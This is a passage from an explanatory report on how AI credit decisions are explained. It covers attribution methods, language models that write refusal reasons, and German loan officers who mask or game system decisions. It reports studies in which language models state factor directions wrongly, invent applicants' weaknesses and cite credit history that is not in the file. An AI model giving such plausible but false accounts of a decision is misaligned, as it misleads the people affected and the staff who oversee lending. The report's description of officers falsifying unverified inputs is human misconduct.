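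*Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation represents the model's behaviour for a particular applicant. Researchers measure it in several ways, and Shanklin and colleagues show that these measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. One test removes the factors named in the explanation and checks whether the score changes, while another keeps only those factors and checks whether the score stays the same.

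Suppose a customer has a recent bankruptcy and a large unpaid debt, and the model would refuse them for either one. An explanation that names only the bankruptcy passes the second test, because the bankruptcy alone is enough for a refusal, but it fails the first, because the model would still refuse the customer without the bankruptcy. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the right test depends on what the explanation is for. By that standard, the first test matters more if the customer wants to know what to fix, and the explanation then needs to name both problems.

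Comparing explanation methods also helps show how far to trust a list of reasons. Pratama and Tseng found that SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten most important factors but ranked them differently. Owning a home, the top factor in LIME, came eleventh in SHAP. A printed list of four reasons depends on the ranking, so the choice of software can determine which reasons the customer is given.

Lin and Wang (2025), in *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, used the same explanation method on 100 models trained on the records of 30,000 Taiwanese credit card customers, changing only the random starting point. The models predicted default about equally well. The credit limit was the most important factor in 96 of them, and the least important factors also kept their ranks. Factors in the middle varied much more, and one took 25 different ranks, from 15th to 61st. These are rankings of overall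 importance, so they don't show how often an individual's reasons would change. Some refusals will depend on a factor that matters to few other customers, and their explanations may be the least stable.

Other tests had similar results, though their scores are hard to compare. *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026) found LIME noisier than SHAP. On a set of German credit records, its stability score for LIME ranged from 0.64 to 0.79 depending on the type of model. *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) found that both methods fell below its own threshold for acceptable robustness on two financial datasets. However, it tested them on a neural network, whereas the banks at the ECB's workshops mostly used decision trees.

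### Language models that write the explanation

Lenders have begun to experiment with language models as the last step in explaining a refusal. According to *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2026), institutions are using them to turn SHAP values and internal rules into ordinary sentences for relationship managers and call-centre staff. Officers would much prefer a paragraph to a column of numbers, but the danger is that a paragraph can read well even when it is wrong.

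Language models do well when they only have to copy. In *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk*, Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave three commercial models a ranked list of factors and asked for the same ranking back. The models made one error in 3,000 attempts, changing "past 2 years" to "past 2 months". The test was easy because the models returned only factor names and did not have to say whether each factor helped or hurt.

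Geng and colleagues also withheld the ranking and asked the language models to name the four factors that had mattered most, given the applicant's details and the predicted risk. On average, the answers matched between 6% and 23% of the true top four. Picking four of the 24 factors at random would match about 17%, so some models did worse than chance. Giving the models two worked examples raised the best result to 52%. The models probably relied on general ideas about what makes a borrower risky. An officer who pastes a customer's details into a chatbot and asks why the bank refused the customer would get this kind of answer.

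Giving a language model the attributions does not fully solve the problem when it has to write the explanation in prose. Pratama and Tseng gave a language model the main factors behind a refusal, with their directions, and told it to translate them. The applicant wanted to borrow $92,000, a full year's income, for a business venture. The model's explanation listed the applicant's age, income and business plans as reasons for the refusal, although the attributions showed all three *lowering* the risk. It omitted the size of the loan, by far the largest factor. Pratama and Tseng examined only one case, did not estimate a failure rate, and used a language model that was tiny by current standards.

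Van den Bulck and colleagues asked five language models to explain decisions about 100 rejected applicants in each of four datasets, including loan applications from 1970s Germany. Each model received the three most important factors and their SHAP values. On the loan data, the best model correctly stated whether a factor had helped or hurt in 98% of cases, and the worst did so in 60.5%. More expensive models made fewer of these mistakes, so lenders can probably reduce them by using better models.

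Most of the errors were what Van den Bulck and colleagues call *plausible falsehoods*. The language model presented a factor that had helped the applicant as a reason for the refusal, usually because the factor sounded bad. For example, having no current account counted in the applicant's favour in the German data, and the weakest model never described it correctly.

Sometimes all three of the most important factors were favourable compared with the baseline, as could happen with Ruth, who is above average but still falls short. This was true of a third of the adverse decisions in the data on school students. With no unfavourable factor among the three to cite, two of the language models invented weaknesses, telling students who had never failed a class that they had "faced challenges in the past".

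One of the cheaper models made these errors more often for women. It tended to list the current account as the main reason whatever the attributions showed, and this was correct more often for men. As a result, it identified the main reason correctly for 90% of men and 65% of women. Hiding the applicant's sex would not fix this, because the error came from the other details in the file.

The reasons are even less reliable when the language model also makes the decision. *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026) tested language models on real American mortgage applications, changing only the neighbourhood. One model adapted for finance often cited credit history, although the applications contained no credit information. In Georgia, it did so 52.6% of the time when the home was in a Black neighbourhood and 45.9% of the time when the same application listed a white neighbourhood. An officer who received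 that reason code would have no way of knowing that it wasn't based on any credit information.

Pratama and Tseng propose three automatic checks before any text reaches a reader. Every factor in the text must come from the list the language model received, its stated direction must match the attribution, and the largest factor must appear. If a text fails, the system prints a fixed template instead. The checks require little computation and would have blocked the explanation of the $92,000 loan. But because they compare the text only with the attributions, they will pass a text that accurately reports attributions based on a badly chosen baseline. They will also pass one that calls the translator's finances unstable.

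## What loan officers lose when the system decides

Some of the people who now pass on the reasons for a credit model's decisions used to decide loans themselves. *What Do I Do in a World of Artificial Intelligence?* (Strich, Mayer and Fiedler, 2021) studies a large German bank where loan officers, whom the paper calls loan consultants, no longer decided on small private loans.

The bank wanted to stay anonymous, so the researchers call it Main Finance. They call the system CleverLoan and its supplier, a German IT company, AI Provider. Main Finance is a group of about 900 institutions with more than 9,000 branches and some 135,000 employees. During 2019 the researchers interviewed 53 people at the bank (39 loan officers and 14 managers) and 11 at the supplier. They also attended meetings and read internal reports.

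They studied *professional role identity*, meaning how a worker answers the questions "Who am I?", as a member of a profession, and "What do I do?" Before the system arrived, experienced loan officers could answer both by pointing to their power to lend. Officers described themselves as creative artists and problem solvers who made dreams come true, and one compared the job to being a mayor or a pastor. Afterwards, most experienced officers felt the system had reduced them to data entry assistants.

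### Why the bank automated small loans

Strich and colleagues give four motives for introducing the system at Main Finance. The company was losing customers to online banks, which charged less and could process a loan in a few days instead of a few weeks. It had too many low-skilled service staff and too few qualified loan officers. Too many borrowers were defaulting, which management blamed on officers' inconsistent and subjective judgements. The small-loan business was becoming less profitable as a result.

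The staffing problem explains much of what happened to the officers. Automation had left front-desk staff with less to do, but the bank saw itself as a responsible local employer and preferred to keep them. German labour law also often forbids dismissing people because technology has taken over their tasks. If a system decided the loans, a receptionist could do a loan officer's job after a short training course. The bank was therefore using the system to reduce its need for expertise, and experienced officers were right to think that theirs had lost value.

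AI Provider had worked with the bank since 2001. Its first tool applied preset criteria and made a recommendation, which the officer could change or ignore. The version of CleverLoan launched in 2017 made the decision itself and set the interest rate and other terms. It covered private loans of up to $100,000, mostly unsecured, for things like cars, holidays and home improvements.

Strich and colleagues report that decisions became immediate, defaults fell and profits rose, as the bank had wanted, and that management planned to automate parts of other businesses, including commercial loans. The paper gives no figures for these improvements and has no comparison group, so the randomised experiment at the American car lender is much better evidence that software can reduce defaults.

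### One application, before and after

Strich and colleagues illustrate how the work changed by describing a loan officer, Sarah, and a customer she has known for years, Tim, who wants $80,000 to renovate his house.

Under the old process, Tim explains his plans to Sarah, who decides to lend and tells him which documents to bring. Two weeks later she reviews them and notices that he sometimes overdraws his account and still owes money to another bank. She approves the loan anyway because of their relationship and sets the terms. An internal department verifies the information. Tim signs the contract the following week and receives the money five days after that.

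Under the new process, Sarah types Tim's details into fixed fields while he sits there, then submits the request. The system, CleverLoan, collects more data from outside sources, including SCHUFA, the German credit bureau, and refuses the loan within a few minutes. It also produces a guideline for the rest of the conversation. Tim's debts are too high, so Sarah suggests that he apply again once he has repaid them. Tim offers to pay more interest, but Sarah has no power to accept. If the system had approved the loan, he would have had the money the same day.

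This example isn't an especially good case for the old process. Sarah lends to a man with overdrafts and another debt because she knows him, and the bank blamed its defaults on this kind of judgement. But the new form has no field for soft information that might show the overdrafts are harmless.

European law required CleverLoan's decision rules to be comprehensible, and Strich and colleagues report that they were, so somebody could verify them. But only a few managers and employees at AI Provider knew the rules, and nobody at Main Finance did, including its managers. Officers therefore lacked an explanation mainly because the supplier didn't share its rules, rather than because of the attribution problems that make complicated models hard to explain.

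After large numbers of refugees arrived in 2015, repayment data showed that people who had recently moved to Germany defaulted more often, and CleverLoan began to refuse anyone who had lived there for less than six months. AI Provider's management board had to approve that criterion before it went into the system. So part of the authority that loan officers lost went to a board at another company, which the bank's customers would never meet.

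### How experienced officers protected their standing

After the change, Main Finance had two kinds of loan officer with the same job description. Strich and colleagues call those who had previously decided loans themselves *self-reliant consultants*. The others, *AI-dependent consultants*, were new to the bank or had moved from areas such as the front desk and reception. The experienced officers saw the system as a threat, and Strich and colleagues identify four mechanisms these officers used to protect their identity.

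The first was *foresighted consulting*, which meant approaching customers before they asked for anything. CleverLoan alerted officers when a customer missed a payment, had unplanned expenses or applied for a loan elsewhere. One officer invited in a customer who had applied to another bank, explained that combining all the customer's debts would bring better terms, and won the loan for Main Finance. A sales manager at the supplier praised this as giving customers money "before they even know they need it." The practice may well help someone who is paying too much interest, but it also involves pitching loans to people who are short of money, and the interviews do not show how those customers fared.

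Officers also offered *enhanced consulting services*, which mostly meant selling other products. The system suggested products that matched a customer's creditworthiness, and officers had more time to discuss them because they no longer assessed the loan. One officer would ask borrowers what would happen if they became too ill to work, then bring up a savings account. Experienced officers told the researchers that they deliberately played down the loan and spent the conversation on products where their advice still mattered.

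A third mechanism was *self-elevation*, in which experienced officers stressed their superiority to the newcomers. One said that the newcomers would be helpless if the system went offline and could not explain a refusal because they had no insight into what the system evaluated. This is a rival's opinion, and the experienced officers had not seen the system's rules either. But they knew how lending works in general, which would help them guess why the system refused a loan. At least one newcomer admitted struggling to explain some decisions convincingly.

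### Changing the answer by changing the data

The remaining mechanism was *data manipulation*. Some experienced officers worked out which details the system did not verify and changed them to get a different decision. One officer described customers who had lived in Germany for less than a year and got a red light. When the officer changed one year to two, the light might turn green.

This officer said the limit was a year, but Strich and colleagues elsewhere put it at six months. The rule may have changed, or the officer may have guessed wrong, since officers could learn the rules only by watching what the system refused. An officer who has to infer the rules this way can falsify an application that would have passed anyway.

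AI Provider responded with software that looked for suspicious patterns. Its former chief executive said the company could see when an officer changed the data after a refusal, but knew that some changes only corrected typing errors. The company tolerated some manipulation. It intervened when manipulations clustered in one branch, but a single officer usually faced no consequences. The company had an interest in sounding well informed, and nobody outside it checked how reliably its software distinguished cheating from correction.

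The officer cited sympathy for a customer who seemed nice and a wish "to get back a certain capability." The loan records that Berg and colleagues analysed suggest a financial motive. Officers at that bank, who also had no power to override, could earn a bonus of up to a quarter of their salary based on the loans they made, and the bank ranked them against each other at least once a week. They tried hardest on larger loans, which paid them more.

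Their attempts also looked more like manipulation than correction. Before the bank tightened its cut-off in 2009, loans that only just qualified had a first-year default rate of 12.15% if officers had scored them more than twice, and 7.09% if they had scored them once or twice. Defaults were higher when the attempts were close together. They were also higher when officers had lowered the figures they entered for a customer's debts or living costs, which they could do by leaving something out, whereas adding income would have required a document.

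*Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (2020), the published version of the study, finds that manipulation was widespread and that officers with poor results did more of it towards the end of the year. It estimates that the incentives behind this behaviour cut the bank's return on equity (profit relative to shareholders' capital) by 1.5 percentage points.

The two studies make up for some of each other's weaknesses. Loan records can show how often officers changed the figures and what it cost, but not whether they did it to earn a bonus, to help someone they trusted or because they enjoyed beating the software. Interviews can reveal these motives, though people who admit to falsifying records will tend to give the kindest explanation. Strich and colleagues describe manipulation only among experienced officers. This fits the loan records, where officers who had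 recently used the scoring system more often made more attempts per application, but newcomers may also have been less willing to confess.

Manipulating data is a poor substitute for the authority officers had lost. If the recorded facts are false, a learning system could also infer the wrong things from a customer's repayments.

### What the newcomers gained

The job opened to the AI-dependent officers because loan officers no longer had the authority to decide loans. They had previously welcomed customers, filled in transfer forms and made appointments, and would not have qualified to make those decisions. Strich and colleagues found that these officers used three mechanisms to strengthen their new identity.

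*Responsibility transfer* meant leaving the decision, and any argument about it, to the system. One newcomer liked being able to show the refusal on the screen to a customer who objected, because it ended the discussion. The fixed sequence of fields also protected officers from mistakes, since they could not forget to ask for a required consent.

Newcomers practised *illustration of consultation*, using the system's guideline to show customers what the decision meant and what they could do next. One explained everything in the guideline's terms so that customers would at least leave feeling they had received good advice. This gave officers some confidence, but no reasons beyond those in the guideline.

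*Reassurance* came from a live chat and video link to AI Provider. Newcomers had often been afraid to ask questions in case they looked incompetent. Now they could ask AI Provider, even repeatedly, without leaving the customer or letting a colleague know. Being able to answer customers immediately also helped them feel like proper loan officers.

The chat solved a problem, but it probably had a drawback that Strich and colleagues do not discuss at length. A newcomer who asks an experienced colleague about a strange refusal may learn something about lending, and the colleague may notice that the system has made a mistake. When the newcomer asks the supplier instead, the bank gets neither benefit, although AI Provider presumably learns where its users get confused.

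The two groups differed in more than experience, so comparing them does not establish that experience makes people dislike such systems. One group had lost status, while the other had in effect been promoted. An experienced officer who was promoted at the same time might have been perfectly happy, and some newcomers' satisfaction may fade as the job stops being new. The researchers interviewed people only once, about two years after the launch, so they could not track how these feelings changed. Their account of the old job also relies on the officers' memories, and people who have lost a job they loved may remember it as better than it was.

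The interviews are good evidence that these seven responses occur and of what officers thought they were doing, but not of how common each response is across 9,000 branches. German employment protection may matter too, because it kept many experienced officers in jobs they might have lost at a bank elsewhere. The bankers that Lee and colleagues interviewed in the United States had similar trouble answering for decisions they could not change, which suggests that at least this part of the experience is not unique to Germany. *Who am I in the age of AI?* (Mayer and Strich, 2024) later examined identity at three organisations that had introduced AI for decision-making, and described pitfalls that may arise from different ways of introducing it.

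### Losing the skill as well as the authority

The job at Main Finance clearly required less skill than before, since former receptionists were now doing work that had once required special training. That alone does not show that the officers themselves became less capable. *Unintended Consequences of Introducing AI Systems for Decision Making* (Mayer, Strich and Fiedler, 2020), a companion paper on the same bank, discusses whether they did.

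*Artificial Intelligence in Organizations* (Benbya, Davenport and Pachidi, 2020), an editorial introducing that paper, summarises its findings. Employees felt that they had lost competence and reputation, and they found the system's decisions unpredictable. Senior managers had wanted loan officers to need less expertise, but they worried that staff were losing their expertise and their capacity for critical thinking, and that some were misusing the system.

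One manager said that employees "would now make nonsense" of loan decisions if they had to decide for themselves, because they no longer understood the loan business. Danielsen (2023) quotes the manager in *The Emotional Risk Posed by AI (Artificial Intelligence) in the Workplace*, a philosophical paper that draws on the companion study. Staff also reported that CleverLoan systematically excluded certain groups of customers and sometimes offered different interest rates to two people who looked identical to them. Because they did not know why, they felt this as a moral burden.

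The different rates might have had a good explanation, such as something in the customers' SCHUFA records, or they might have been errors. An officer who understands lending well is more likely to notice an odd rate and describe it well enough for someone to investigate. Strich and colleagues similarly point out that the newcomers lacked the knowledge to question a decision, so errors in the system could go undetected.

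One employee in the companion study had stopped worrying about the decisions: "I more or less don't care which loan goes through and which doesn't." Danielsen takes this as a sign that staff lose their sense of care when they lose responsibility. But the same employee also said that neither they nor the bank took any risk with CleverLoan. The supplier's former chief executive said that the bank, not AI Provider, would bear the loss if an officer had deliberately manipulated the data, as though this were an exception. These remarks suggest that AI Provider normally covered defaults, which may be why the employee stopped caring about them. That would not explain indifference to wrongly refused customers, whom the arrangement did nothing to protect.

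The evidence that individual officers lost skill is weaker than the evidence that the job changed, because it consists only of what managers and staff said about themselves and each other. A better test would give officers old applications, ask them to decide, and compare their decisions with whether the borrowers repaid. Repeating the test after several years would show whether officers who had stopped deciding loans got worse. The manager's remark about nonsense may also have applied mainly to newcomers, who had never had the skill.

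The officers' old skill may not have been much use for predicting default. The bank blamed its officers' judgement for its losses, and other research has found machine-learning models substantially better than loan officers at processing recorded data. But officers also need expertise to notice an implausible input, tell a customer which debt matters, or recognise an unusual case that somebody with authority should look at. A bank could reasonably let the software predict defaults and still regret losing people who can do these things.

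A shortage of skilled staff becomes a problem when the system stops working well. During the pandemic, the American car lenders that still employed human underwriters could send them only a small extra share of applications, because trained staff were scarce. Strich and colleagues recommend that experienced officers train and supervise newcomers, and that everyone learn the basics of the loan process so that they can spot errors. Main Finance would have to do this fairly soon, because its workforce was ageing and it was struggling to recruit qualified loan officers even before it automated the decision.

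## How loan officers explain refusals they do not understand

A loan officer who does not understand a refusal still has to tell the customer something. Mayer and colleagues studied what officers at a large German bank said in these cases. Between January 2019 and January 2025, one of the researchers spent about 31 days observing officers, including in their meetings with customers, and spoke to 55 officers and 15 customers. The main response they describe is *masking*, in which officers hid the system's reasons and gave the customer reasons of their own.

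The bank is almost certainly Main Finance, because the two have about the same number of employees, officers at both stopped deciding loans in 2017, and Mayer worked on both studies. Some of the 55 officers may be among the 39 that Strich and colleagues interviewed in 2019, so the two studies are best read as accounts of the same bank. Only the newer one includes customers.

### The page of reasons

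Officers told Mayer and colleagues that they used to explain refusals with reasons customers could easily understand, such as the size of their existing debts. They showed some customers a chart or a calculation and just talked to others. One officer would say that a refusal was for the best because the loan would have pulled the customer into a spiral of debt, and an officer who had looked at the debts and made the decision could say that honestly.

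When the new system refused a loan, it also produced a one-page bulleted list that approximated the rules behind the refusal. The list was meant to help the officer understand and explain the decision.

The reason given on the page did not always help. One officer described a customer who was refused despite having an above-average income and no debts. The page gave the reason as an "unstable financial situation", and the officer asked, "What is that supposed to mean?"

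"Unstable financial situation" may have referred to something that officers used to look for themselves. Another officer recalled becoming suspicious whenever a customer's monthly expenses varied a lot, especially if the account was sometimes overdrawn. A model could detect the same pattern in account records, and the phrase would describe it fairly. If so, the first officer and the system disagreed less than it seemed. This is only a guess, and the first officer had no way to check it either.

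Sometimes the page gave a reason that contradicted what the officer could see, such as low income when the officer considered the customer's income above average. Such a mismatch is worth investigating. Somebody may have mistyped the income, the system may not count part of it, or even an above-average income may be too low for the amount requested. A typing error is easy to correct, and a customer who has asked for too much can ask for less. But Mayer and colleagues describe officers responding by looking for a different reason to give the customer.

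### How masking works

Masking starts when the officer reads the refusal and the bullet points without showing the customer the screen. The officer then explains the refusal in ordinary lending terms, such as income, assets and credit history.

Masking can be honest. If the page lists high debts as the reason and the officer agrees, explaining that in plainer words helps the customer, who doesn't need to see the original. Masking becomes deceptive when the officer does not understand or believe the listed reason and gives a common reason for refusals instead. Mayer and colleagues use the same term for both and do not report how often officers did each.

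Two substitute explanations appear in the study, a new income threshold and a bad credit history. One officer found it convenient to tell customers that inflation or changes in the currency market had led to new thresholds, which the officer had made up. "How should the customer know?" this officer said, adding that one could always argue that the threshold protected the customer from taking on too much debt, which is the old reassurance about the debt spiral.

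Telling a customer that the income threshold has risen is a clever choice because it explains why a good income is no longer enough, makes the refusal nobody's fault, and is hard for the customer to check. It might also happen to be true, since the bank's criteria did change and officers could not see them. A bad credit history is riskier to invent because customers know something about their own finances.

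In one meeting the researcher observed, an officer looked at the screen and told a customer that the bank had refused the loan because of a problematic credit history. The customer was surprised and said they had no outstanding debts. The officer kept insisting that there must be a negative entry the customer didn't know about, and the customer replied, "Mhm, okay, weird."

Mayer and colleagues do not report what was on the screen that day, so the officer may have been right. Someone with no current debts can still have an old missed payment on file. But arguing that an entry *must* exist sounds more like guessing than reading it from the screen.

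Other customers gave in just as politely. One said, "Okay, if you say so; I guess you know best." Another wondered whether they had failed to understand, and thought about trying a competitor. An officer could easily mistake these replies for acceptance.

Harvard Business Review's *When Employees Are Held Accountable for AI-Generated Decisions* (2026), a shorter account by the same researchers, adds that several customers who asked follow-up questions noticed the officers' confusion. These customers doubted that the officers understood the decision, and some decided to move to another bank.

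It is hard to know how much masking had to do with customers leaving. Customers who are refused a loan have good reason to try another bank, whatever the officer says. The study has no comparison group of refused customers who heard the system's actual reasons, and 15 customers are too few to estimate how many would leave in either case. But some of the customers interviewed saw through the explanations, which casts doubt on the officers' belief that masking protected their reputation.

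### Why officers kept masking

Mayer and colleagues think masking lasted because officers rarely learned that it was failing. A customer typically applies for a loan once, or a few times over several years. An officer who blames a customer's credit history will probably never hear that the customer checked the record and found nothing wrong, or that another bank approved the loan a week later.

Customers also had little reason to complain. They felt they knew too little to argue with a banker, and leaving was easier because no contract tied them to this bank. The bank's records presumably don't show whether a refused customer left because of the refusal or the explanation.

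This account is convincing but incomplete. The customer with the supposedly bad credit history did object, and the officer kept to the same explanation. If more customers had complained, officers would have learned that their explanations were poor, but not what the real reasons were, because only the supplier knew the system's rules and officers had only the bullet points.

Fear also motivated the officers. According to Harvard Business Review, they hesitated to admit their confusion because customers expected them to be experts, and some feared for their jobs. One officer worried that customers would start entering their own data, and described telling them about the system as "rationalizing myself out of the equation." Another said that you don't want to admit to a customer how much you depend on the technology, and that customers need to see some value in visiting a branch when they could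 apply online.

So officers had an interest in keeping customers from learning who made the decision, apart from any wish to give them a satisfying answer. Even an officer who understood every refusal might have kept the screen turned away. Better explanations from the system would remove only one of the two reasons for masking.

Masking may not protect loan officers' jobs in the long run, because a website could give the same vague remark about income thresholds. During the last field visit, in 2025, a manager worried that customers would feel the technology did everything and would switch to a digital bank. Mayer and colleagues take this as a sign that masking may backfire. But the manager's worry is about automation in general, and it would exist even if no officer had ever made up a reason.

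### Who masks, and how often

Some officers at the bank seem to have been open about the system. The newcomers whom Strich and colleagues interviewed relied on its guideline, and one was glad to end an argument by showing the customer the refusal on the screen.

This is hard to reconcile with Mayer and colleagues' explanation for masking. They argue that experts hide an AI system when clients see their expertise as special, because the system then threatens something valuable. But a branch customer probably couldn't tell a former receptionist from someone with 20 years in lending, and would have treated both as experts. The newcomers, however, had no old authority to defend, and the system had given them a better job. Masking probably depends on what officers have lost as well as on what customers think of them.

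Mayer and colleagues do not separate newcomers from experienced officers when they describe the bank, so they cannot test this. They also do not count how many officers masked, or in what share of refusals. The study included 31 days of observation at the bank, compared with roughly 170 at the biotechnology company and 180 in recruitment, its other two settings. Main Finance could get a rough count fairly easily by asking refused customers what reason they had heard and comparing their answers with the bullet points.

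Main Finance is also an unusual bank. *Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025), the research behind HIIG's account of German lending, draws on 13 interviews with 19 experts, ten of whom worked for lenders. At those lenders, staff could take an unusual case out of the automated process.

One adviser described a man who had accepted severance pay shortly before retirement. His pension would start in exactly ten months, and the severance money easily covered the gap, but the rating system treated him as having no income. The adviser knew why the system would refuse him and why that would be a mistake, and the bank's staff could overrule the system. An adviser in that position has much less need to invent a reason.

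People can also refuse loans for bad reasons. In the same study, an adviser complains that colleagues turn down business customers because somebody else in the same industry once defaulted. That may be a poor reason, but the colleagues know what it is and could tell the customer.

### American officers with even less to go on

Lee and colleagues interviewed five American finance workers (two bankers, two branch managers and a loan officer), who got less information from their systems than the German officers did. The loan officer described answers such as "no" and "refer with caution", which made it hard to educate customers, something this officer saw as part of the job. One of the branch managers said that the system was much faster than the old process but left staff without information they needed to help people.

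A loan officer recalled two friends, one of whom had referred the other. Their situations were very similar, but the system approved one friend and refused the other. The officer could only say, "Uh, I don't know man, I'm sorry."

Even a well-informed officer would find it hard to explain why a customer was refused when a friend was approved. The two may have had nearly identical scores on opposite sides of the cut-off. The officer could explain this in general terms, but only after finding out that the refused customer was close to the cut-off. The officer normally couldn't discuss the friend's file, for privacy reasons.

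This is the only open admission of ignorance that Lee and colleagues quote, so it is not evidence that American officers are generally more candid than German ones. None of the five is quoted as making up reasons, but the study could easily have missed this, because the researchers did not interview customers and an officer who sometimes invents reasons might not mention it in a single interview. The German fieldwork, by contrast, lasted six years and included real consultations.

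### What the American workers wanted instead

*The AI-DEC* (Lee, Lee and Mutlu, 2024) describes a design exercise that the same five people did after the interviews. Each worker first picked the kinds of question they most needed the system to answer. They then used cards to build an explanation, choosing its content, form and timing, and whether they could respond to it.

Workers wanted to know which factors had counted against the customer, in terms they already used. The only warning they might get was a phrase such as "multiple high-risk factors", which doesn't identify the factors. A loan officer's design used credit scores and the debt-to-income ratio, which is the share of a customer's income that goes on debt payments, along with a list of ways to save money. A customer who hears that debt payments take up 45% of their income can check the figure, dispute it or try to bring it down.

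They also wanted to know what the customer could change. In the interviews, one banker asked, "Which levers do I need to pull?" All five designed something to help them plan what to do after a decision. The loan officer wanted "test functions" to show how changing an input would affect the result, such as whether a customer could borrow more and still qualify for an inspection waiver.

Test functions would let the officer produce counterfactual explanations on demand. A printed counterfactual contains whichever changes the software selected, but an officer sitting with a customer could try changes the customer could actually make. For example, the customer may be unable to earn more but happy to buy a cheaper car.

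Test functions would also let a dishonest officer find out which figure to falsify. Officers at the European bank that let staff rescore applications already used repeated attempts to do this. A lender that offers test functions would be wise to keep tests separate from the real application and to check any figure that changes between the two.

The third request was for a way to tell the system about unusual circumstances. The software gave the two branch managers few ways to record that a medical-insurance problem or a natural disaster had caused a bankruptcy. In the design exercise, three of the finance workers wanted a system that would prompt them for their expertise in such situations.

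A loan officer's note about the cause of a bankruptcy does not override the refusal, and it helps the customer only if the model can use it or somebody with authority reads it. Otherwise the note may do harm, because the customer goes home believing that someone is looking into the case.

The branch managers may also be wrong about what the cause of a bankruptcy implies. Someone who went bankrupt after an illness may still be ill or have no savings left, even though a one-off disaster is plausibly weaker evidence of how a person handles money than years of overspending would be. A lender that recorded the causes could eventually compare how these customers repaid, at least the ones it approved, instead of relying only on the officers' hunches.

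Lee and colleagues asked workers to design these explanations on cards but did not build them. Nobody has shown that customers would understand them better, or that officers who feared looking unnecessary would use them.

### Four ways to answer the customer

Suppose a customer has a steady income and no debts, and the page of reasons mentions only an "unstable financial situation". The officer can mask the reason, admit to not understanding it, read it out or blame the system. The table compares what each response does. "Observed" means researchers saw it happen or somebody involved reported it. "Inferred" means it seems to follow from the response but no study here has checked it.

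| Response | Truth | Customer's next step | Officer's standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | False or a guess when the officer doesn't understand the reason (observed) | The customer may work on the wrong problem (inferred) | Customers defer, but some notice the officer's confusion (observed) |
| Admitting ignorance | True (inferred) | None, unless the officer can ask someone (inferred) | Officers fear losing respect (observed), but whether they do is unknown |
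| Reading out the system's reasons | As accurate as the page, which only approximates the rules (inferred) | Clear if the reason is specific, and otherwise little help (inferred) | Newcomers feel more competent (observed), but customers' views are unknown |
| Blaming the system | True about what produced the refusal, but leaves out why (inferred) | None (inferred) | Ends the argument (observed), but may make the officer look unnecessary (inferred) |

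Masking is the worst of the four for the customer because it is the only one that supplies false information. If an officer wrongly blames a bad credit history, the customer may spend weeks getting the record, have an unrelated entry removed and apply again, only to find that the system refuses the loan for the original reason. If that reason was based on a typing error, the customer has lost the chance to spot it. The lender may also break the law by giving a false reason.

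Reading out the page can work well when the reason is specific, as it was for Tim, the customer with high debts in Strich and colleagues' example. Even a vague reason such as "unstable financial situation" lets the customer object that it doesn't fit, which might prompt someone to check the data.

Officers who blame the system are honest that they did not make the decision, a fact that masking conceals. But blaming the system can still mislead customers into thinking that no person is responsible for the system or its rules. It also ends a discussion that the customer may have good reasons to continue.

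Officers seem most afraid of admitting ignorance, and there is less evidence about how customers react to that than to any other response. The American loan officer did not report what the customer thought of the apology. The German officers were convinced that an admission would damage them, but they assumed that customers would otherwise believe their explanation, and several did not. In practice, the officers dealing with those customers could either admit their confusion or let the customer work it out.

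An officer could also combine the honest parts of these answers by reading out the reason, saying that it is hard to reconcile with a steady income and no debts, and promising to find out what it refers to. This uses the officer's expertise, since seeing that the reason is odd takes some knowledge of lending, and it draws attention to a possible mistake. Neither the German nor the American research describes an officer doing this, so its effect on customers is unknown.

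A loan officer's promise to find out more about a refusal helps the customer only if somebody can answer the officer's question. Main Finance had a live chat with its supplier, but the supplier did not share the system's rules with the bank. An officer who asked several times what "unstable financial situation" meant and never got a proper answer would probably stop making that promise.

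## How seed sorters and recruiters learned to explain AI decisions

The loan officers at the German bank had found no better way to explain a puzzling refusal when the fieldwork there ended in 2025. Mayer and colleagues compared them with seed sorters at a plant-breeding company and recruiters at a consumer goods firm, who also had to present AI decisions they could not change. The sorters and recruiters started with explanations that left their listeners unsatisfied, but later changed how they explained the decisions.

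### Seed sorters who studied the machine

The plant-breeding company has about 3,000 employees. One of the researchers did fieldwork there between March 2021 and April 2023, and interviewed 15 seed sorters and eight supply chain managers. The sorters had to explain themselves to the managers, who decide which buyer gets which seed and arrange the shipping.

Sorters used to judge seed by hand. They rubbed the seeds, looked at them in their palms and chose among 150 sorting parameters, such as colour and shape. They then told the managers what was wrong with the batch. The managers mostly trusted them, but one questioned the removal of a large part of a tomato batch because there might not be enough left to fill an Eastern European order. The manager wanted to know if the defects really mattered.

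In 2017 the company's board decided to invest in an AI tool that combines X-ray, chlorophyll and light-based images with a model trained to tell good seeds from bad ones. The machine sorts the seeds immediately after evaluating them, so nobody can overturn its decisions. Sorters now loaded the machines, switched them on and off and cleaned the floor. They also had to explain the results to the managers, using a report that showed a graph and the main features of each batch.

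At first the sorters masked the output, as the loan officers did. If the machine classified a batch as low quality, a sorter would look for a visible defect and give that as the reason, without knowing whether the model had used it. One admitted to mentioning colour or size "even if that was not the reason from the model".

The managers accepted this for a while, but they could not tell from "colour" which country a batch would suit. One manager called to ask why the machine had rejected so many seeds. The sorter hesitated, glanced at the graph and said it was probably discolouration. Later that week the manager complained in a team meeting that such answers were not enough to plan with.

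Meanwhile, the sorters were watching the machine's images every day. They noticed small differences in colour, texture and internal structure that their old criteria had not covered, and wondered whether these meant slow or uneven growth. Nobody could tell them, so they studied the seeds and the machines themselves. They began to show managers particular parts of an image and explain what these might mean, for instance that some seeds would come up late.

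Mayer and colleagues call this practice *enhancing*, which means adding newly learned expertise about the system's output to fit the explanation to the listener's needs. It requires *interpretive expertise*, the learned ability to say what an output means in a particular case and when it is likely to be wrong.

Managers started bringing ambiguous batches to the sorters, and these occasional conversations became weekly meetings. The sorters explained patterns such as uneven chlorophyll levels, which can indicate uneven germination. They also asked where a batch was going and what mattered to that buyer, so they knew what to look for in the images. They ran small research projects to see which image features correlated with results in the field, and they taught supply chain staff to distinguish real defects from cases where the model merely had low confidence.

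When a sorter says that a pattern means late germination, the claim is about the seed, and it can be true even if the model rejected the seed for another reason. This was good enough for the managers, who needed to know where to send the batch and had little use for knowing how the model worked. A refused borrower, however, needs to know the actual reason for the refusal. An officer may be right that an irregular income makes instalments harder to plan, but the bank may have refused the loan for a different reason.

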